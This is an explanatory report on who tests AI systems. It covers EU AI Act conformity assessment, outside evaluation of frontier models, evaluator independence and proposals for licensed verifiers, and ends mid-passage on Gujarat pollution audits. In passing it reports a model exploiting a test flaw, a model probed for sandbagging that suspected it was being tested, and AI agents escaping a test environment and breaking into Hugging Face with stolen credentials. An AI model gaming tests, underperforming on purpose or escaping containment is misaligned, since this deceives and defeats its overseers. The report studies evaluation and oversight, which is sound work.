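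The act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system, according to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*. "Independent" more likely means that the provider must keep the testing data apart from the data it used to train and adjust the system than that a model may not write its own test. The definition does not require an independent person to write or run the test.

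A rule meant to protect privacy may push providers toward model-written tests. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a provider may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, to look for bias only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not be adequate. A provider could cite the hiring experiment to justify using real résumés, since résumés written by the model cannot show how it treats people's own writing. But testing for self-preference doesn't require sensitive data, because the provider only needs to know which résumés people wrote themselves.

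### Internal control, step by step

Once the company has its test results, it can assess its own compliance. Article 43 prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas on the act's list, including employment, education and access to essential services. The company checks its own procedures, documentation and design process, then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database.

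The company in the example can take all of these steps honestly. Its procedures exist, its report is accurate, and the screener beat the threshold. Internal control is good at exposing missing paperwork, but it gives nobody a reason to repeat the test with different résumés.

Before assessing compliance, a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk, despite being in a listed area, because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments kept this duty to register but reduced the information the provider must supply. The résumé screener should not qualify for this exemption, because the act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

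The company must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count, and suppliers release new models several times a year. The new assessment would again be internal. If the company reused the 200 résumés, the new model would at least be tested on résumés written by a different model. But the company could also have the new model write a new set, and then the model would again be tested on résumés it wrote itself.

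### What a notified body could do differently

Some systems go through an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how this works:

1. The provider chooses a notified body, submits its documentation and declares that it has not made the same application to another one.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the data used for training, validation and testing.
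3. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
4. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can ask for access to the model itself, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate, or refuses and gives detailed reasons. Afterwards it audits the provider periodically, and it may test the system again during those audits.

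The third step is the important one for the screener. An examiner who opened the file of 200 résumés might notice that they all read alike and ask for a test on résumés written by people. If the company refused or ran the test badly, the examiner would have to run it. The examiner would need a working copy of the screener and some human-written résumés, but not access to the model's parameters.

But the notified body must run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the provider's, and Annex VII doesn't require it to check who wrote the original test either. An examiner who checked the report without reading the résumés would see a score of 90% against a threshold of 85% and could be satisfied. Outside assessment gives someone a chance to find the fault but doesn't guarantee that they will.

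Of the eight areas on the list, only biometrics can lead to this procedure. That area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by bodily characteristics or try to recognise their emotions. A provider of such a system may still choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards for meeting the act's requirements. Common specifications, which are technical rules set by the Commission, can serve the same purpose. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body.

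The number of outside assessments may therefore fall as standards become available. Every provider of a listed biometric system needs a notified body until standards exist, after which a provider that applies them in full can assess itself, as the screener's company does. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority carries out any required outside assessment instead of a notified body.

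### AI inside regulated products

The act also covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. For these products, the provider follows the conformity assessment in the product's law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment.

The July 2026 amendments to Article 43(3) expanded this check to include an assessment of the quality management system and the periodic audits that follow. The old version already applied Annex VII's rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model. Notified bodies that already assess these products may also assess the AI in them if they have passed certain checks, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

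It also makes clear that adding AI to a product does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, as long as they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If a system is both part of such a product and in a listed area, the product's procedure applies. These rules do not affect the résumé screener, which is ordinary software.

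### Later deadlines and products already on sale

The company does not yet have to do any of this. The requirements for high-risk systems in the listed areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendments did not postpone the part of the act that contains Article 43, but the article has no practical effect yet because the requirements a provider would assess, and the duty to assess them, do not yet apply.

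A company that sells its screener before December 2027 may avoid the assessment for much longer. The requirements apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amendments' preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling others of the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a screener sold only to private employers might never have to.

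Providers therefore have a reason to sell before the deadline and then change as little as possible. A product that keeps the same language model would soon fall behind its competitors, so many companies will probably give up the exemption within a year or two. Those that keep it will be selling the oldest and least tested systems.

### When the AI Office is in charge

If the same company or corporate group makes both the screener and the language model, the amendments give supervision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Exceptions cover areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but not hiring. If unrelated companies make them, as in the example, national authorities normally remain in charge.

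The AI Office can investigate a product by inspecting a company's premises, ordering the company to give it access to a system, and appointing independent experts. It can also impose fines. But a hiring tool can go on sale without the office's approval.

The new Article 75(1e) does give the AI Office a role before sale, but only for systems that require an outside assessment. For instance, if a company builds a face-recognition system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can take the work away at once if the body does it badly. Under the ordinary procedure, by contrast, the provider may choose any notified body. The provider still pays the notified body directly under the new article.

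Hiring tools use internal control, so Article 75(1e) does not apply to them. Its arrangement would still be useful for a screening tool from a large AI developer. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a good result, and an examiner working for the Commission would have less reason to please the developer.

### Arguments for self-assessment

The most practical argument is that there are too few qualified examiners. The amendments' preamble cites delays in setting up the national authorities and the conformity assessment framework as a reason for the new deadlines. If every hiring, education and credit tool needed a certificate, providers could wait a long time for one, and overstretched examiners might do little more than read the paperwork. The act's original preamble presents the limits on outside assessment as suited to an initial phase, while professional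 certifiers still have more experience with physical products than with this kind of risk.

Cost is another concern, especially for small companies. Providers would have expenses beyond the fee for the first certificate. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is needed. A company that updates its product every few months would spend a good deal of time and money on these reviews.

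Supporters can also point out that a company takes a legal risk when it signs a false declaration. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the relevant duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. Authorities can inspect products after they go on sale, and anyone affected can complain to the authorities. People can also ask for an explanation of some decisions that relied on a high-risk system.

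For a small company, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. With a turnover of €2 million, it would risk at most €60,000 for breaking most duties and €20,000 for supplying misleading information. The amendments extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies.

### Where the critics have a point

Critics have objected to self-assessment since the act was a draft. In a joint opinion in 2021, the EU's data-protection authorities asked for outside assessment of high-risk systems as a general rule. The hiring experiment provides a more specific objection. Fines deter a company from lying about a fault it knows of, but the company with the screener believes its test, which is wrong in a way its own staff are unlikely to notice.

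The same fault is also hard to detect once the tool is in use. A rejected applicant sees one decision and can't tell that people who used a certain AI model did better. An accurate explanation, such as that the résumé scored 66 and the pass mark was 70, wouldn't reveal this. The employer sees all the résumés but usually doesn't know which AI model, if any, each applicant used. The pattern would appear only if someone ran the same candidates through the screener with their résumés worded differently, as the researchers did, and nobody has a duty to do that. The provider must monitor the product after sale, but it would be looking for problems it has already thought of.

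An inspector who did suspect the problem could find it in a day or two with the company's documentation and a few hundred real résumés, so inspection is a reasonable safeguard against faults that authorities know to look for. To make this fault better known, Xu, Li and Jiang suggest that outside audits of hiring tools include measures of self-preference, and that employers be required to disclose their use of AI to screen résumés and the safeguards they have.

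Outside assessment also has limits. Notified bodies can fail, as one did when it certified the maker of faulty French breast implants. An examiner who used a closely related language model to write a second set of test résumés would repeat the company's mistake. Independence matters most here in the test material, and the company could get much of it by collecting real résumés itself. But a company whose test already shows 90% has little commercial reason to look for a lower figure, and an examiner would not have that problem.

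### How the Commission could require outside assessment

The European Commission could change the rules for hiring tools without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend the Annex VII procedure, or parts of it, to any of the seven areas where providers now use internal control. It would do this through a delegated act, which amends details of a law. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission has held this power since August 2024, initially for five years, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

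Before using the power, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Both conditions are sensible but could lead to delay. Evidence about internal control will be scarce until December 2027, when companies must start carrying it out. Much of that evidence will come from the companies themselves, and the screener's file would count as a success.

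Capacity is unlikely to grow by itself either, because notified bodies have little reason to hire people who understand recruitment software when no provider needs their certificate. The amendments added an official list of the kinds of AI system for which a body can seek designation. Of the systems in the eight listed areas, it includes only the three biometric kinds, although it also has general categories for text-processing and generative AI. The Commission can add to this list by delegated act too, so it could create a category for hiring tools before making outside assessment compulsory.

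The words "or parts of it" allow for a narrower check than full certification. The Commission could give notified bodies access to a hiring tool's test data and have them run a small test of their own, without fully reviewing the provider's quality management. This would cover the step most likely to catch the screener's fault, and it would take less of the examiners' time.

### Unfinished standards

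Much of the detail about testing will come from harmonised standards. The European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a standard listed there gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following a standard would make the company's declaration harder to challenge, though the screener would go through internal control either way.

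The standards are late. In July 2026, the EU's legislators cited the delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk requirements, and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready by the new dates. The amendments also have the Commission request further standards that cover the AI Act and the product safety laws together.

The first draft standard for the AI Act to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft turns Article 17 into specific controls a company can put in place and audit. The standard will give a presumption of conformity only after it is adopted and listed in the Official Journal. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the 2025 draft includes requirements for assigning responsibilities, managing data,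 and verifying and validating the design.

A quality management standard mainly ensures that a company has a testing procedure and follows it. The screener's company could meet such a standard with its 200 résumés. The standards on data and accuracy could deal with self-preference better, by requiring a provider to record which person or model wrote each set of test items, set the correct answers and did the grading, and to include some items that the tested model had no part in writing. This would need no change to the act and would cost little compared with a certificate. Standards are voluntary, so a company could still ignore the rule, but it would lose the presumption of conformity and would have to document how else it had met the act's requirement.

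## Outside evaluation of the most capable models

The language model inside the résumé screener comes under different rules from the screener itself. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, needs no conformity assessment before its provider releases it. But according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the act does require providers of the most capable models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The act does not require anyone outside the company to write, run or grade the tests.

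### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to test their most capable models and to have independent external evaluators test them too. A company may skip the outside tests if its model is about as safe as one already on the market, or safer. It may also skip them if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are sensible, but the company first judges for itself whether they apply.

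Signatories must also give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that under the code this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose an access level to match each meaning:

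| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to words | Substantial | Large improvements in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine its inner workings fully and train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the release depends on the result |

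The difference between white-box and black-box access matters most when a model's refusals hide dangerous abilities. Evaluators with white-box access can train the refusals away and see what the model can do, while those with black-box access have to ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse.

If Charnock and colleagues are right that AL1 matches current best practice, a company could satisfy the code while showing evaluators very little. The time evaluators get with a model also varies, from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

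### US laws, bills and a voluntary accord

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

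Several newer measures deal directly with outside evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares those in place or under discussion by October 2026. An independent verification organisation is an expert body licensed to check whether AI systems meet set requirements.

| Measure | Status in October 2026 | What it provides for |
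|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | The state approves verification organisations, but developers need not use them |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five approved organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Audits twice a year by federally licensed organisations; overrides some state laws |
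| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large developers must have an assessment every six months by federally licensed organisations |

Of the state laws, only the one in Illinois requires outside audits. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. California will have such an authority, but developers do not have to hire the organisations it approves.

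Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. Kalkar and colleagues object that it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a biological weapon or cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator could report a serious but smaller danger, but no one would be required to act on the report.

The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirement, although President Trump called it morally binding. According to Reuters' *US administration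 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company will apparently choose its own auditor.

### Who runs the tests in system cards

Developers were using some external evaluators before any of these measures. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and others ran the remaining 166 or so, an average of roughly two per card.

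The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of charities, companies and governments funds the evaluations, and the funding is more concentrated than chance would explain.

These figures depend on what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer left an unwelcome outside test out of its card, the test is also missing from the 519. Undisclosed payments would make an evaluator look more independent than it is. The count also gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of work by specialists, so 68% does not measure the developers' share of the total effort or of the evidence that decided a release.

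### Five parts of independence

How independent an outside evaluation is depends on who ran the test, who wrote it, who graded the answers, who paid, who granted access to the model and who could stop publication. An evaluator can be independent in only some of these ways.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. For instance, in a 2025 exercise run jointly by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya's researchers helped decide what to test, but they may have been unable to repeat the test or check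 the results.

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its resources had at most partial independence. This is partly because the researchers define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests. But an evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test its next model also has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if nobody asks for that.

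The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluation in a standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, evaluators need:

- access to the model, at least enough to ask it anything they choose and ideally including its inner workings
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
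- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

The standard also addresses pay that depends on the result. People who own shares in the company, or whose close family do, must recuse themselves. These conditions cover four of the five parts fairly well but are weaker on payment, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on this result may still hope for another contract.

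Outside evaluation mostly takes one of two forms today, and a third exists mainly as a proposal. The table shows who usually controls each part:

| Part | Outsiders re-run the developer's tests | Outsiders run their own tests | Full audit, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Developer | External evaluator | Auditor, who can also use the developer's tests |
| Grading | External evaluator, by the developer's rules | External evaluator | Auditor |
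| Paying | Usually the developer | Developer, government or charity | Usually the developer for now |
| Granting access | Developer | Developer | Developer, under standard terms |
| Publishing | Often needs the developer's approval | Often needs the developer's approval | Auditor draws the conclusions, but the public may see only a summary |

### Re-running the developer's tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, lists three purposes of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), including confirmation and robustness. Confirmation means checking how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness means examining the same safety claims with different methods.

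The most direct way to confirm a developer's results is to run the tests again. Evaluators rarely repeat all of them and instead concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, such as when a model only just falls short of a dangerous ability. Rerunning tests can reveal programming mistakes, scoring rules that favour certain answers, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a question. The evaluator needs almost the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the full scoring rules, and developers may be unwilling to share all of these.

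Re-running a test does not show whether it was the right test to run. An outsider who put the same 200 model-written résumés through the hiring tool would get 90% again, and one who repeated a safety test with the same Claude model as judge would reproduce any leniency towards Claude. The repeat result would look like independent support for the original, although both would contain the same mistake.

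Evaluators can also review a test's design without running it. They might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of biology. They could notice that one model wrote the questions, supplied the answer key and graded the responses. However, a reviewer who only reads the documents will miss errors in the software.

OpenAI used a review of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company had trained the model further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed its final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why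 it had rejected the others. This helped readers judge the review, although OpenAI still decided which advice to take.

### Outsiders' own tests

External evaluators who write their own tests are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. METR, for example, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4, based on automatic scoring, was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Without those cases, the estimate fell to about six hours.

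OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives this example, recommends that evaluators report:

- the claim they are testing: what a model can do, how well its safeguards work or how it compares with other models
- what the tasks involve
- the exact system, including its tools, settings, safeguards and "harness", the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps
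- the budget of time, attempts and computing power
- how they tried to bring out the model's best performance
- how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals, faulty questions, and answers that the model had already seen.

Differences in test method can have large effects on results. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as large a budget for simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. A score from the smaller budget would have understated what a determined attacker could achieve.

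The list leaves out who paid the evaluator and who could veto the report. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least one version of each test through Codex, its own programming tool. This is reasonable, because many users will rely on Codex and a crude harness can make a model look weaker than it is. But it makes the developer's software part of an outside test, so evaluators should use other harnesses as well.

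Some outside tests are possible only with unusual access. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to perform badly by letting it know that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which would have been much more reassuring if Apollo had seen only the answers and not the model's written reasoning. In 52% of these conversations, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in versions without the incentive.

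Developers can still control what outsiders publish. Contract extracts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to get written approval for any publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several critical results have been published under these terms. However, the extracts do not limit its veto to those two grounds, and readers cannot tell how many reports, if any, were withheld.

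OpenAI also offers to compensate all its external evaluators, with money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says the compensation never depends on the results. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI can still choose whom to hire next time.

### Audits with access to internal records

Tests can show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer kept its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would interview staff and examine training, security, decision records and the use of models inside the company before release. They could therefore find out whether a developer had repeated a disappointing test until the model passed, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

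An audit could provide one of four levels of assurance:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what outside evaluators do now. They mostly study a particular system and depend heavily on what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the next goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would take still fewer of the company's statements on trust.
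- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

The two highest levels are not yet feasible. These levels describe how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusion, while Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator can see. Access and confidence are related, but good access does not guarantee much confidence. An evaluator with complete access to a model for three days might still have to accept the company's word that it is the version customers will use.

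Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own criteria, while companies could correct factual errors. A conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed, for instance after a major update to the model. The researchers call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but their proposal does not depend on finding one.

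Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, contributed to the proposal. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations would probably get more work if developers adopted it.

### Why developers keep tests in-house

One reason is that a developer's own staff know how it built the model and where earlier versions went wrong, and can test it throughout training. The Frontier Model Forum therefore argues that outside assessment should complement internal work, not replace it. But outsiders sometimes know more. For example, few AI companies employ many specialists in biological weapons, and some of the relevant information is classified.

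Security is a stronger reason to limit outside evaluators' access. A version of a model without safeguards could help criminals if it leaked. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design to a competitor, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as secure rooms, temporary accounts and background checks. The risks justify limiting what evaluators copy or take home, but not letting developers block conclusions they dislike.

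Outside evaluation also takes time. Company staff have to prepare access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a month of testing may delay a release. A developer fixing a fault can test a new version the same afternoon if its own staff run the test, so it makes sense to keep everyday testing in-house. Releasing a much more capable model is different, because the developer knows months ahead that it will need an evaluator.

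### The Hugging Face investigation and three dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records.

The investigation was closer to an audit than most outside testing, but it was short. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Outside investigators can therefore also end up depending on judge models and, like developers, need to check those models'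 verdicts against human ones.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its first statement, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from the Wall Street Journal, the company said an investigation had confirmed this. It later added that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking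 out.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get it removed. METR declined to comment.

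OpenAI has published too little for an outsider to decide who is right. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and it must be able to protect its secrets. But investigators need employees who will tell them where to look. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less, even if all three dismissals were justified. Clear written rules about what employees may share with evaluators would protect both the staff and the company.

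The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and the following month it included METR in a new programme.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is standard practice for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers, but it would be harder to defend for a finding that customers need to know before they rely on a model.

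OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as the first participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms, which illustrate how mixed independence can be:

- **Writing and grading:** Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and can use some of its own tests and software.
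- **Paying:** Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and office space.
- **Granting access:** For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- **Publishing:** Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

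Transluce says its access is not equivalent to an employee's. The most serious limit is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because those models may be more capable than any on sale. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so the findings will at least reach someone other than the managers responsible. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is a simple and effective safeguard because it lets readers see where the evidence is limited.

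Apollo Research has a team of six and a four-month period for its work with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz reasonably compares its role to contract work.

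Critics object that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and chooses which employees they can interview. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx adds that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as real, voluntary progress but agrees that it does not keep the promise. That assessment seems fair, because the evaluators will learn things that no outsider could learn from a system card, but OpenAI can narrow or end the arrangement at any time.

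### Proposals for licensed verification organisations

Kalkar and colleagues want to take these decisions away from the developer. They compare the current system with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could try another agency if they disliked the result. Under their proposal:

1. An oversight body decides which verification organisations qualify and checks samples of their work.
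2. Companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separately governed administrator chooses the organisation for each evaluation and pays it.
3. Before testing, the organisation writes down its question, its methods, the version of the system and the evidence it needs. The oversight body checks that these requests are proportionate.
4. If a company objects to a request, it proposes an alternative, and a neutral authority makes a binding decision.
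5. The company can dispute the findings or correct faults, and the organisation tests the system again after any correction.
6. The company and the oversight body receive the full report. The public receives a statement of what the organisation tested, the overall result and its limits.

Under the proposal, an evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" as a result. Suppose an evaluator has ten questions and the developer withholds the records needed to answer three of them. Today the report could say that the model passed all seven checks without mentioning the other three. The proposal would require the report to list those three as not assessed, so the developer would gain much less by withholding records.

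The verification organisations could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, because they might earn more from the advice than from the evaluation. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The fees are modelled on the US drug industry, where companies pay for the regulator's review of their products but do not choose the reviewer. The scheme would not work without a law that makes payment compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

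Most of the US measures focus on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Kalkar and colleagues would extend verification to ordinary uses that can do serious harm, including hiring. They would limit each result to a particular use, because a model that drafts emails safely may still be a poor judge of job applicants. Under their proposal, an evaluator of a résumé screener could get information from both its seller and the developer of the underlying model. In the EU, by contrast, a notified body has no role in assessing such a product.

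Under the plan, a short public statement could leave out important details, and a weak oversight body could undermine the whole system because it would oversee the fund's administrator. Moving control to new institutions also does not make the evaluators better. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that qualified evaluators are scarce, that many share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff, and that no reliable method yet exists for answering some of the questions they would face. Evaluators who think alike may make the same mistakes no matter who pays them, as judge models from different companies do.

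The researchers suggest checking evaluators' skill by giving them cases with known answers, as forensic laboratories do with their staff. Where possible, the evaluators would not know which cases were tests. A body outside the verification organisations would prepare the cases, because an organisation that wrote its own could leave out the faults it tends to miss.

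## Pollution audits and breast implants: who chooses, pays and tests

No one has tried Kalkar and colleagues' plan to pay AI evaluators from a common fund, so there is no evidence from AI on whether it would work. Other industries have used outside assessment for much longer, and two cases show in detail how it can fail. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured the effect. In France, a manufacturer filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for about ten years while a notified body certified its quality system.

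### Audits that factories bought for themselves

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. For most of the smaller ones, a private firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose the firm and paid it. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

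Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping some of the work. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit of this kind. The researchers left 240 plants under the ordinary system and randomly selected the other 233 for a treatment with four parts:

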